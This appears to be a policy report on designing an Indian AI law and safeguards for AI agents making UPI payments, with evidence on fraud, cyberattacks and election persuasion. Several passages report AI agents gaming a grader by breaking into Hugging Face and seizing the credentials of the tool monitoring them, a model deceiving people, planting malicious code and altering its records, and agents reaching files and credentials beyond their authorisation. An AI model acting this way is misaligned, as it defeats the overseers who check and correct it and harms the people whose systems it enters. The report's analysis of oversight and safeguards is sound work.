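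The law could also apply to companies based on what they do. Pardhi's Bill covers developers, deployers and users of AI across India, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill*. The officials Aryan spoke to in April were also thinking of companies. Covering companies by activity leaves few gaps, but it makes the definition of AI very important, and the Bill's definition is far too broad. It includes any computer system that can do tasks that typically require human intelligence, which could include a chess program or a spelling checker.

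The better choice is to regulate high-risk uses and powerful models separately, as the EU and South Korea do. Rules for high-risk uses would cover AI's effects on ordinary borrowers and job applicants, almost none of which a frontier-model law would reach, but they would not address the danger that Krishnan called existential.

### How to grade the risks

The EU Act has roughly four tiers. It bans a few practices, places strict duties on high-risk uses, requires companies to disclose things like chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves the rest alone. Under Sen's simpler scheme, "soft regulation" would be enough for less serious harms, while systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights would face binding duties.

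Sen would make companies disclose whether their own systems qualify. Companies have a reason to say their systems don't, because a qualifying system needs an impact assessment and an official safety certificate. South Korea lets companies ask the ministry for a ruling in doubtful cases. India could do the same and penalise companies that classify their systems dishonestly.

A list of high-risk uses is more predictable than a general definition, but it has to be specific. If India treated all of finance as high-risk, as Tiwari suggests, a chatbot that gives a bank's opening hours might need approval before use. The EU's list includes scoring a person's creditworthiness but leaves out fraud detection, although banks do both.

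The list should also reflect how discrimination works in India. According to SCC Online's summary, Pardhi's Bill says that AI decisions in policing, credit and employment must not be based only on race, religion or gender. The summary does not mention caste, and the word "only" could let a lender that marked down Muslim applicants argue that its model also looked at their income. If the Bill uses this wording, it needs redrafting.

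### Duties before release

The proposals range from asking a company to check its own work to making it wait for permission:

| Check before release | Who supports it in India | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company audits its own model | Sen, for lesser harms | Quick and cheap | The company marks its own work |
| Independent experts test it | Ravindran and Joshi | Harder for the company to hide bad results | Few qualified testers |
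| A ministry certifies it | Sen, for high-impact systems | The public gets a clear answer | Delays; the ministry shares the blame for failures |
| An authority approves each sensitive use | Tiwari; Pardhi, for surveillance | Stops harm before it starts | Delays; officials may refuse useful systems |

Incidents involving AI agents revived the debate about independent testing in September, as Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported.

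Self-audits are better than nothing. A 2024 assessment, cited in Tech Policy Press, looked at the voluntary pledges that AI companies made to the White House. It found that companies did more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and more watermarking of AI content, but that the pledges failed badly on consumer protection. Companies seem to keep promises that engineers can carry out without hurting the business.

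Certification by MeitY would require much more money. The IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of ₹103.7 billion. According to the Standing Committee's report, about ₹205 million of that, or 0.2%, is for safe and trusted AI, including the AI Safety Institute. Computing power gets more than 200 times as much. If MeitY had to certify every high-impact system in India on a budget like this, it would either take a very long time to reach each one or sign certificates without checking much.

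Approval before release has also fared badly in India, where MeitY quickly dropped its 2024 permission requirement after an industry backlash. Pattanaik cites this to argue that a single ministry can reverse rules as easily as it issues them. An Act would be harder to abandon, but industry would also fight harder to keep an approval requirement out of it.

Independent testing is the most promising of the four for powerful models, because there are few such models and they could do great harm. The law would have to stop developers from choosing a lenient tester, perhaps by letting the regulator pick one from an approved panel and charge the developer. For an ordinary high-risk use, such as a clinic's diagnostic tool, a documented self-assessment that a regulator can inspect is probably enough.

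Ravindran and Joshi also want tiered access, which would make a model's release gradual. For example, a developer might give a model's full hacking abilities to a bank security team that it has vetted, but not to anonymous users. This is a useful middle course between banning a model and releasing it to everyone, though it does not work for a model that anyone can download.

### Duties after release

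Testing will miss some problems, so a law also needs to deal with incidents that happen afterwards. The article in Tech Policy Press argued for a firm basis for the Guidelines' voluntary incident reports and national database. A statute could provide one by specifying which incidents a company must report, to whom and how soon. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. India already requires companies to report cyber incidents within six hours, so a deadline of a day or two for serious AI incidents would not surprise them.

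Sen would go further and have companies immediately publish any model behaviour that causes concern. Researchers and customers would learn about problems sooner, but so would criminals. If a company discovers that a simple phrase makes its agent reveal passwords, it should tell the regulator at once and the public after fixing the fault.

A February column in The Sunday Guardian called for AI systems in high-impact uses to automatically log their main inputs, their outputs and the model version, so that regulators, courts and the people affected could reconstruct a decision and challenge it. Without such logs, the column warned, "no later law will be able to retroactively recover the missing audit trail". This is a strong reason to introduce logging early, even if the rest of the law takes years. Pardhi's Bill also requires records, but of a developer's compliance with ethical standards.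 Those records might show that a company trained its staff on bias, but not why its model rejected a particular applicant.

Logs create a privacy risk because they contain details of people's finances and medical histories. The Act should therefore limit who may see the logs and set a deadline for companies to delete them.

### Who would enforce it

Pardhi wants a new Ethics Committee for Artificial Intelligence to write ethical guidelines, monitor compliance, review sensitive systems and hear complaints. Its chair would need expertise in ethics and technology, and the other members would include experts in law, data science and human rights, and representatives of academia, industry, civil society and the government. A specialist committee could notice problems that cut across industries. But the government would appoint the experts and decide how many to have, and the committee would also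 approve surveillance, presumably including the government's own. A fixed number of members and protection from dismissal would make the committee more independent.

Sen would have MeitY certify high-impact systems. The ministry already leads on AI and could start sooner than a new authority. But it has a serious conflict of interest, because it also promotes the industry and would certify some products in which the government has a financial stake.

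The Guidelines relied on sector regulators, which have continued their work without waiting for an Act. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) reports that the telecoms regulator published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunications on 30 October. Like the frameworks of the RBI and MeitY, the draft starts from seven principles. A telecoms regulator knows far better than an ethics committee what happens when a model misroutes emergency calls, but it has no particular reason to know whether the same model can also write computer viruses.

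Sector regulators should supervise uses of AI, and a small statutory body should supervise powerful models. That body would need to be able to pay engineers close to market salaries, which Indian ministries generally cannot do.

### Fines and compensation

Pardhi's Bill proposes penalties of up to ₹50 million (roughly half a million US dollars) per violation for unauthorised surveillance, discriminatory decisions and a lack of transparency, according to Bar and Bench's *Bill in Parliament proposes penalties of upto ₹5 crore*. The data protection Act allows fines 50 times as large. A company with annual sales of $10 billion takes in ₹50 million in about half an hour, while a start-up with six employees might have to close to pay it. Fines based on turnover, as in the EU, are better for both. India's competition law already allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

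The Bill would also let the authorities suspend or revoke a company's licence to deploy AI. Large companies would fear this penalty far more than the fine, but the clauses that SCC Online summarises do not specify who needs a licence or how to get one.

The proposals are weakest on compensation. People harmed by AI could complain to Pardhi's committee, but SCC Online's summary lists only fines and the loss of licences as remedies. Sen calls for "user protection measures" without saying who would pay an injured user. Copying the EU's AI Act would not solve this, because the EU deals with compensation mainly in a separate law on defective products. The revised version of that law, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and does not require the victim to prove negligence.

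India could require whoever deploys an AI system to compensate the victim first, then let that company recover money from the developer if the model was at fault. A patient harmed by a hospital's AI system, for example, would only have to sue the hospital, which has the lawyers and the contract to pursue the developer. The Guidelines' principle that responsibility should follow function, risk and diligence could settle the dispute between the hospital and the developer, but it would be a poor rule for the patient's claim because the patient has no way of knowing how diligent anyone was.

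### Who would be exempt

Officials want flexibility for start-ups, and one told Aryan in April that the framework would include regulatory sandboxes. Paperwork is hardest on small firms, but a hiring tool that rejects women does the same damage whatever the size of its maker. Giving small firms simpler forms, free advice and lower fines would be better than exempting their high-risk products from testing.

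An exemption for research would be harmless for most university work, but a law that began only at release would not have covered the incidents Ravindran and Joshi were writing about. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that were still being tested broke out of their testing environments. An exemption could still protect researchers who work with small models or in properly isolated systems.

The most contentious exemption is the one for the state. Pattanaik describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because Telangana state's Samagra Vedika system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. The system dropped thousands of families, who then had to prove that they were poor enough to qualify. No law required an official to explain the decision or review it. Most of India's existing AI rules apply to platforms and private companies, so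 they would not have helped her.

Pattanaik concludes that the law should hold the state to the same standard as business. The case for this is strong, because a family that needs subsidised rice can get it only from the government, while a borrower can try another bank. The EU Act exempts defence and national security, but it treats systems that decide who gets public benefits as high-risk.

India's data protection law suggests that the government will want more freedom than that. Anandan (2026) explains in *India’s GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked* that the Act lets the government exempt whole agencies by notification and, for five years, suspend any provision. State bodies can also process personal data without consent to deliver benefits. The Supreme Court is considering a constitutional challenge to the exemptions.

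The court has been less willing to write rules for AI itself. In August it declined a petition for guidelines on how the central and state governments use AI, and asked the central government to consider the petitioner's request (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*). This leaves the matter with a government whose own use of AI the guidelines would restrict. Pardhi's Bill does cover law enforcement and surveillance, although her party leads that government.

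An Indian AI Act would probably have to exempt the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Parliament could limit the exemption to named purposes and still apply the law to welfare, tax and ordinary policing.

### Two systems under three designs

To show how these designs differ, the table applies Pardhi's Bill, Sen's scheme and an Indian copy of California's law to two hypothetical systems. The first is a model that an Indian bank uses to decide small business loans. The second is a general-purpose agent that a foreign company offers to Indians, which can write software, send emails and make payments.

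| | Pardhi's Bill | Sen's scheme | A frontier law like California's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for the loan model | Ethics review, transparency, bias prevention, records | If high-impact: impact assessment, user protection, MeitY certificate | None |
| What the loan model escapes | Compensation; perhaps a ban on using religion as one factor among several | Every binding duty, if it does not count as high-impact | Everything, although RBI guidance still applies |
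| Duties for the foreign agent | Transparency, bias prevention, records | If high-impact: the same as above; otherwise voluntary audits and disclosure | Published safety plan and test results, incident reports |
| What the foreign agent escapes | Tests for hacking and loss of control | Every binding duty, if it does not count as high-impact | Everything, if its model is below the threshold; otherwise, duties on ordinary errors |

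Pardhi's Bill fits the loan model fairly well, because credit is one of the sensitive areas it names. It fits the agent poorly, because it would require the developer to be transparent and prevent bias, and an unbiased agent can still empty someone's bank account.

Under Sen's scheme, the bank could argue that a loan of ₹300,000 does not significantly affect anyone's life, safety or fundamental rights. South Korea avoids this argument by naming loan decisions in its Act, and an Indian Act should do the same. How the scheme would treat the agent is even less clear. The agent could affect someone's safety if it controlled medical equipment, but most people would use it to book trains, and its developer would prefer to have it judged by that use.

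The frontier law, by contrast, would not help the borrower, but it would require the agent's developer to explain how it tests for catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, if Indian authorities could enforce the law against a company abroad. The law would not cover an agent built on a smaller model, even if that agent made the same mistaken payments.

The EU-style Act that Pattanaik and Tiwari favour would cover both systems, because it has separate rules for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. It would also cover cases where one system takes over the other's job, for instance if the bank replaces its old model with the foreign agent to assess loan applications. Under the EU Act, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose takes on the main duties for that use. The bank would then have to test for bias in a model it did not train, so the Act also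 requires the model's developer to give technical information to firms that build on it. Neither Sen's scheme nor SCC Online's summary of Pardhi's Bill includes such a duty. A large bank might get the information by contract, but a recruitment agency with twenty employees would have little chance of getting it from a frontier developer unless the law required it.

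## Safeguards for AI agents

A user can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent that makes a mistake has already sent the email, deleted the file or paid the wrong seller. Checking afterwards helps much less, particularly with payments through India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which reach the recipient within seconds. Indian commentators therefore began to discuss agents separately from other AI in September 2026.

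### The debate in the press

Incidents abroad prompted much of the debate. In the most serious, a leading developer was testing about 1,200 copies of an unreleased model on nearly 900 security puzzles. According to Ravindran and Joshi, some 700 of the copies worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. Nobody had instructed them to do this, and they were trying to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could cheat it. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, and the developer took about two months to fully understand what had happened.

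An Australian case is closer to what an Indian ministry might face. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for public figures on medicines spending gained access to non-public files on a government statistics portal. Seth (2026) discussed the case in *When AI agents go rogue*, an October column in The Pioneer, and asked how India would cope. India's election platforms withstood more than 6.8 million malicious hits on counting day in May, but those were conventional attacks.

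Ravindran and Joshi wanted to require companies to report such incidents. They also wanted a permanent staff of experts to measure, monitor and inspect AI systems, and thought India's governance framework lacked one. Chatterjee's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* quotes the lawyer Prashant Mali, who said that regulating what AI says was no longer enough and that the next rules "must regulate what AI can autonomously do". Chatterjee argued that neglecting safety would eventually slow adoption, because failures become more serious as systems become more autonomous.

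The most extensive proposal came from Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, who told Business Standard that India needed an independent regulator that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay unsafe releases. His company would probably gain from compulsory testing, but he is right that an industry body without these powers can only coordinate.

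Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, thought a blanket law would be premature. He told the newspaper that India mostly uses other countries' models, so such a law could burden start-ups for little benefit. He would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale or a system deployed in India caused systemic harm. But he wanted binding rules now for AI systems deployed in hiring, credit, insurance and public services.

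The two men therefore disagree more about the underlying models than about agents in use. Both would regulate an agent that decides who gets a loan. Only Padmanabhuni's regulator could have intervened before the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody had deployed the agents involved. It would still have needed authority over a foreign developer.

Without waiting for rules, some Indian companies were limiting how much their AI systems could do alone because they feared rogue agents, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026).

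In November, the opposition MP Manish Tewari (2026) called the threat "more real than we think" in *Agentic AI*. He cited a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used several fake identities to deceive real people while trying to plant malicious code in a public software project, and had altered its earlier records when challenged.

### How often agents fail

OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected model behaviour in September, Business Standard reported. In some, models concealed mistakes or acquired credentials without authorisation. These cases and the incidents above show how agents can fail but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar tasks agents completed without trouble.

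Even a low error rate would matter in India. UPI handled 24.51 billion payments in August, according to *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026). If AI agents made 1% of them and got one in a thousand of those payments wrong, there would be about 245,000 mistaken payments a month.

### Indian trials and the Global Fintech Fest

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, began testing agent payments in October 2025 with OpenAI and the payments company Razorpay. The pilot let people shop and pay inside ChatGPT. Razorpay has published video demonstrations of purchases through ChatGPT and from the mobile operator Vodafone. The videos show how a payment should work, but data on how often payments go wrong would be more useful to a regulator.

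*Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails*, by the law firm Khaitan & Co (November 2025), describes an NPCI circular on payments that users delegate to devices. In the firm's reading, the circular laid the foundation for AI agents to start, authenticate and complete UPI payments for their users.

The next planned step was a national standard, the Unified Agent Protocol. Reuters reported on 1 September that India was preparing to let agents make small payments without approval for each one (*India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Routine purchases such as groceries would probably come first. According to Apetrei's *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (2026), NPCI expected that agents would later respond to sales or invest when a price reached a set level.

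NPCI planned to launch the protocol on 10 September at the Global Fintech Fest. Late the previous evening, it told the industry that the launch was on hold, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). The protocol needs clearance from the RBI, and NPCI expected to spend a few months working on user protection and deciding who would be liable if an agent went rogue. One person told the newspaper that the industry needed enforceable guidelines because the existing ones were written for human users.

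NPCI did launch other agent products at the Fest. Two platforms, AiNxt and AtOM, automate companies' internal work (Business Standard's *NPCI launches two new agentic AI platforms* (2026)). NPCI also released an environment, built with the chipmaker Nvidia, in which banks can train and evaluate agents on synthetic data (Business Today's *NPCI, NVIDIA unveil open AI training environment for banking agents* (2026)). Because mistakes there lose nobody's money, the environment is a sensible place to measure agents' error rates before a public launch.

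Sitharaman singled out agentic AI in her speech the day after the cancelled launch, Syed reported. She also said that efficiency and safety should not be competing objectives, according to IANS. In this case they did conflict for a while, and safety took priority. The delay supports the view that sector regulators can act without an AI law, since the RBI's power to approve payment products was enough to hold back the launch.

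### How the proposed safeguards work

Australia's cyber agency recommends giving an agent only the permissions that its task requires. An agent that books trains needs access to a calendar and a ticketing account, but not to medical records. If it malfunctions or someone deceives it, the damage is limited to what it can access. But much of an agent's value comes from broad access, so users tend to grant more than they should. The systems that an agent connects to must also enforce limits. In the Australian case, the agent reached non-public files that nobody had given it permission to read.

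**Spending limits** cap what an agent can pay per purchase, per seller or per day. They are probably the most dependable safeguard against financial loss, because a bank can enforce them even if the agent reasons badly. But losses below the limit can still add up. If one flaw cost a million users ₹500 each, they would lose ₹500 million in total without anyone exceeding a limit of ₹1,000. Spending limits also don't stop an agent from deleting a company's records.

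On 23 November, the RBI proposed more of these controls for all digital payments. Its draft would let customers set limits per transaction, per recipient and per day, and switch off a payment channel at chosen hours, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026). Comments are due by 14 December. The RBI dropped an earlier idea of delaying certain high-value transfers by an hour, which would have given users time to catch an agent's more expensive mistakes.

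With **human approval**, the agent prepares an action and waits for a person to confirm it. This makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting files. It works badly if the agent asks too often, because someone who approves forty requests a day soon stops reading them. Approval can also fail when the person sees only the agent's summary. If the agent has relied on a false claim, the summary will probably repeat it, so the request should show the original price, seller and description.

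**Activity logs** record the instructions an agent received, what it read and what it did. They rarely prevent the first mistake, but if someone reads them, they help settle disputes and stop the same mistake from recurring. Mythos 5's altered records show why a company must keep logs where the agent cannot change them. Monitoring systems need the same protection, because in a later phase of the Hugging Face affair, agents obtained the credentials for the security tool that was meant to monitor them.

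An **agent identity** lets a bank or shop check which agent it is dealing with, whom the agent acts for and what the user has authorised. The Unified Agent Protocol would register and verify agents. In *India May Soon Let AI Agents Make UPI Payments Without Manual Approval*, Kanchwala also lists spending limits and audit trails as possible safeguards. Verification should keep out impostors and let a bank block an agent that has caused trouble elsewhere, but it cannot ensure that a genuine agent is competent. Several rival standards exist, including ones from Visa, Mastercard, Google and the Indian company Pine Labs, so a bank may struggle to recognise an agent registered under another scheme.

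**Circuit breakers**, which Sitharaman asked for, could halt an agent that made, say, twenty payments in a minute. They suit errors that repeat too fast for a person to interrupt. But they don't catch losses that build too slowly to reach the limit, and a strict limit will halt legitimate agents during a festival sale.

The RBI's draft includes a manual "stop switch" that blocks future payments from an account but would leave existing recurring mandates and standing instructions running. If the RBI treats an agent's advance authorisation as one of these, the agent could keep spending after the user presses the switch. The final rules should say clearly that the switch stops agents' payments too.

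The last safeguard is a **named party who is liable**, which gives someone a financial reason to install the other six. Nirav Kamdar, the chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, said in October that liability must rest with a person or a regulated company, never with the agent. In Business Standard's *BFSI Summit* (2026), he suggested that the customer could be responsible if the instructions lack proper limits, and the company if the agent exceeds clear ones. This is a reasonable start, but it favours companies like his, because ordinary people will write vague instructions. Visa's India head, Rishi Chhabra, pointed out at the same event that the existing liability rules were written for humans.

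### An example: the pack of six water filters

Suppose a retired teacher asks an agent to keep her supplied with water filters, which normally cost ₹900 each, and lets it pay an online marketplace through UPI. The agent finds a pack of six at a good price, ₹4,800, and buys it. Only one filter arrives, so she has lost ₹3,900.

If she had paid in the usual way, she would have had to approve the purchase herself. The RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Authentication mechanisms for digital payment transactions) Directions, 2025* require two factors of authentication for digital payments. At least one must be unique to each transaction, except when a card is physically present, according to the law firm Fox Mandal's *RBI Issues Directions for Authentication Mechanisms*. Companies had to comply by 1 April 2026. With UPI, the two factors are normally the customer's registered phone and a PIN.

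The new protocol would build on two existing features that need less involvement from the account holder. UPI Circle lets the account holder delegate payments to a second user, which could be an agent. When NPCI launched the feature in 2024, it limited full delegation to ₹5,000 a payment and ₹15,000 a month. Reserve Pay lets the account holder approve a block of money once, from which the merchant can take several payments. The maximum block is ₹10,000 for up to 90 days, though Apetrei reports that NPCI could change this for agents.

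Both limits are far below the UPI cap for most payments, which Free Press Journal's *RBI Empowers NPCI To Revise UPI Merchant Transaction Limits* gives as ₹100,000. Some verified merchants can accept more.

A Reserve Pay block also applies to only one merchant, and the bank must notify the customer of each payment, according to *NPCI Circulars*, an online compilation by javajack. The agent therefore couldn't use the teacher's block to pay an unknown website. But the merchant here is the marketplace, so the block doesn't protect her from a dishonest seller on it.

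| Safeguard | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Only if she had restricted the agent to sellers she already used |
| Spending limit | The ₹10,000 block would not; a limit of ₹2,000 per purchase would |
| Human approval | Perhaps, if she had checked the seller and its reviews |
| Activity log | No, but it could prove that the listing promised six filters |
| Agent identity | No, because her agent was genuine |
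| Circuit breaker | No, because a single purchase would not trigger it |
| Named liable party | No, but it could get her money back |

The limit per purchase is the best of these safeguards because it doesn't require her or the agent to spot the lie. It would be somewhat less convenient for her, since the agent would have to ask before buying a real pack of six. A good default would be a limit a little above what she usually spends, with her approval required beyond it.

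### Who bears the loss

The teacher would probably bear the loss, unless the seller or marketplace refunded her. India's rules on customer liability deal mainly with payments the customer did not authorise, but she authorised the block and the agent stayed within it.

New rules will apply to payments from 1 January 2027. The RBI (2026) issued them on 24 June in separate versions for seven kinds of bank. The law firm ELP, in *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026), describes them as a substantial expansion of the old framework. They still seem to leave her out. In the version for regional rural banks, RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Regional Rural Banks – Responsible Business Conduct) Third Amendment Directions, 2026*, a fraudulent transaction is one of three things:

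- a third party pays with credentials obtained from the customer by fraud;
- the customer approves a payment under coercion or duress;
- the customer did not authorise the payment.

A false product description is none of these. The March draft mentioned customers who were "tricked", according to the tax website TaxGuru, but the final definition does not use the word.

The result changes if the agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose the teacher had set a limit of ₹2,000 per purchase and a fault in the payment app let the agent spend ₹4,800. She could argue that she never authorised the payment and that the fault was a "third-party breach", a category that includes failures by payment apps. The new rules do not mention AI agents, so it is less clear whether a fault in the agent itself would count as a third-party breach.

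| What went wrong | Payments until 31 December 2026 | Payments from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A false listing deceives the agent, which stays within its limits | The customer bears the loss | Probably the same |
| A faulty payment app lets the agent exceed its limits | The customer probably pays nothing if she reports it within three working days | The customer probably pays nothing if she reports it within five calendar days |
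| A fraudster uses a PIN that the customer handled carelessly | The customer bears losses up to the time she reports it | The same, but she may get partial compensation |

The compensation covers 85% of the net loss, up to ₹25,000, for people who lose no more than ₹50,000. Each person can receive it only once, and the scheme lasts a year. Victims must report the fraud within five days to both their bank and the national cybercrime portal or helpline.

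Oddly, this means the teacher would have lost less if she had carelessly let a fraudster get her PIN and steal ₹4,800. She could then have recovered ₹4,080, with the RBI paying ₹3,120 and the two banks ₹480 each, leaving her with a loss of ₹720. Instead, she loses ₹3,900 because her agent relied on a false listing, although she was arguably less careless.

She has other remedies. The bank must text her about any payment above ₹500, so she would find out quickly. She could complain to the marketplace or take the seller to a consumer commission, although few people would do that for ₹3,900. Her bank could also try to reverse the payment through a chargeback. NPCI limits how many chargebacks a customer can raise, but lifted the caps for fraudulent transactions in March 2025 (NPCI's *Addendum to OC-184 Modification in UPI chargeback rules and procedures* (2025)). Suing the agent's developer would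 be harder, particularly if she used a free version, because the Consumer Protection Act excludes free services.

Agents may need a special rule, even though a human shopper who fell for the same listing would be in the same legal position. A human shopper can judge whether the photographs look wrong, but the teacher relied on a company's product to do this for her. Only the company can improve the agent after each complaint.

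The RBI could deal with much of this before it approves the Unified Agent Protocol. It could require the regulated company behind each agent to refund small losses when someone deceives the agent, unless the customer was dishonest, and let that company recover the money from the seller. This would make agent payments somewhat more expensive, and some customers would make false claims, but it would give companies a strong reason to build agents that are hard to fool. The RBI could do this without an AI law, but it has authority only over payments. Rules for other harms, such as an agent deleting a clinic's files or emailing a patient's records to the wrong person, would have to come from elsewhere.

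## How serious the named risks are

Sitharaman and Krishnan warned of dangers ranging from fraud to existential risk, and there is less evidence for the more severe ones. India tracks how much money its people report losing to online fraud, but for the risk of human extinction there are only arguments and the opinions of people who have thought about it.

### Fraud

India's Home Ministry told Parliament in July 2025 that people had reported losing about ₹228 billion to cyber fraud in 2024, three times the ₹75 billion reported in 2023. An early count by the ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre put losses for 2025 at about ₹198 billion, or roughly $2 billion. The figures come from complaints, so they leave out victims who were too embarrassed to report, and part of the rise may reflect wider awareness of the complaints portal.

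These totals don't show how much of the fraud involved AI. The centre sorts losses by type of scam and attributed 77% of the 2025 total to fake investment schemes. Another 8% came from "digital arrest", in which a caller posing as a police officer keeps the victim on a video call and demands money. A fraudster could use AI to write the messages in the first scam or fake the officer's face in the second, but neither scam requires it.

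Fraud losses fell by about 13% in 2025, even though voice cloning was getting cheaper and better. If AI were already the main cause of fraud, losses should have kept climbing. Banks may have become better at blocking payments, which would hide some of AI's effect, but the fall is still evidence against the most alarming accounts.

Surveys are a poor substitute for official data. In 2023 the security company McAfee reported that 47% of Indian adults it surveyed had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. But people usually can't tell whether a voice on the phone was cloned, many people may know the same victim, and McAfee sells protection against scams.

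Experiments give a better idea of what AI can add. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers and counted who clicked on the link. Among recipients of generic emails, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% both for emails that human experts tailored to each recipient and for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. Each group had only about 25 people, so the percentages are rough. The models tested were much weaker than today's.

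AI lets a criminal send thousands of tailored messages for little more than the cost of generic ones. But the criminal still needs bank accounts to receive the stolen money, and banks and police can go after those accounts whether or not the fraud used a fake voice.

### Cyberattacks

The government recorded about 2.4 million cybersecurity incidents in 2025, up from 1.87 million in 2024 and 1.15 million in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *24.38 lakh cyber security incidents reported in 2025* (2026). Growth slowed from 63% in 2024 to about 30% in 2025. These counts are a poor measure of severity, because CERT-In includes network probes as well as successful break-ins. Security companies publish much larger figures, such as the 265 million attack attempts in IANS's *India records over 265 million cyberattack attempts* (2026), but attempts that software blocks automatically do no harm.

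The *Digital Threat Report 2025-26*, which Krishnan launched in July, gives more detail about the financial sector. Its publishers, including CERT-In and the security company SISA, based it on forensic investigations of real breaches and research into hostile uses of AI. They concluded that in the most damaging attacks, the attacker now appears to be a customer who has logged in properly or an employee approving a normal payment, and the bank notices only after the money has gone. Ranjan (2026), in *‘Digital trust’, not passwords, on target*, describes this as a move away from conventional hacking.

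SISA's founder, Dharshan Shanthamurthy, said India handles nearly 49% of the world's instant digital payments, according to ANI's *Cyber Risks Shift to Trust-Based Attacks in Finance* (2026). ANI's summary changes this to the much more alarming claim that 49% of global digital payments are "at risk". The figure is India's share of instant payments, and criminals steal a far smaller share.

The publishers also warn of "AI asymmetry", meaning that attackers with few resources can now do quickly what used to take a specialist team weeks. They say attackers are also improving faster than defences and regulation. The Pioneer's account contains no estimate of how many attacks involved AI, so the asymmetry is the investigators' reading of their cases. SISA sells the defences it recommends, but it and CERT-In see breaches that victims never make public.

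Evidence from abroad shows more directly what AI can do. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a handful of decisions per target. The attackers got into a small number of the targets. The model sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as stolen secrets, so the attackers had to check its work.

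Models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the Hugging Face break-in of 2026 had done minimal damage but set a serious precedent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by one well-informed person whose company sells such models, and the period it covers ends in September 2027.

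AI may also be weakening some of the mathematics behind computer security. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that the companies had told the US government about weaknesses their models had found. They said these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

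Encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and government messages in India, so a serious weakness in it would matter far more than another rise in phishing. Outsiders can't judge how serious these weaknesses are without the details, which the companies are right not to publish. For now, the statement is a good reason for Indian banks and ministries to find out which encryption they use and how quickly they could replace it, but it isn't evidence that anyone can break into UPI.

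### Election manipulation

Two experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other about how well AI can change minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The use of real donations is a strength because giving money is better evidence of persuasion than telling a researcher that you have changed your mind.

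Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* in November. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

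The results are compatible. Someone who agrees to debate a policy spends the whole conversation on it and hears repeated replies to their own objections. The covert chatbot could address the subject only when it came up, and most people presumably use chatbots far more often for recipes and work emails than for economic policy.

Sitharaman was worried about content that shifts people's opinions without their noticing, which is much closer to the eight-week experiment. That should make her warning less frightening, though not groundless. She was talking about how content is selected, which neither experiment tested, and a video feed watched for two hours a day has many more chances to influence someone than a chatbot that only answers their questions about economics.

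A one-point effect could decide only the closest contests. An average constituency in India's 2024 general election had about 1.2 million votes. If one voter in ten used a biased chatbot and 1% of those users switched to the rival candidate, the 1,200 switched votes would move the margin by 2,400. The 1% figure is probably too high, because changing someone's opinion on one policy doesn't usually change their vote.

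Older data from Indian politics suggests a limited effect so far. For *How prevalent is AI misinformation?*, Garimella and Chauchard (2024) asked people in Uttar Pradesh to share their WhatsApp messages from late 2023. Of 1,858 viral messages, about 1% contained AI-generated content. The sample came from one state and predates the general election, and the count could not include AI-written text that nobody recognised.

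Campaigns used AI heavily in 2024, mostly in the open. *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes* (Christopher and Bansal, 2024) reported more than 50 million AI voice-clone calls in the two months before voting began. Many greeted the voter by name in a politician's own voice, with the politician's approval. The number of calls shows how cheap personal contact has become, but it doesn't show whether the calls won any votes. A campaign could now replace the recorded greeting with a system that responds to the voter's arguments, the form of persuasion that worked best in both experiments. For the next general election, an AI system that can openly and very effectively canvass every voter by phone is a bigger concern than secret manipulation.

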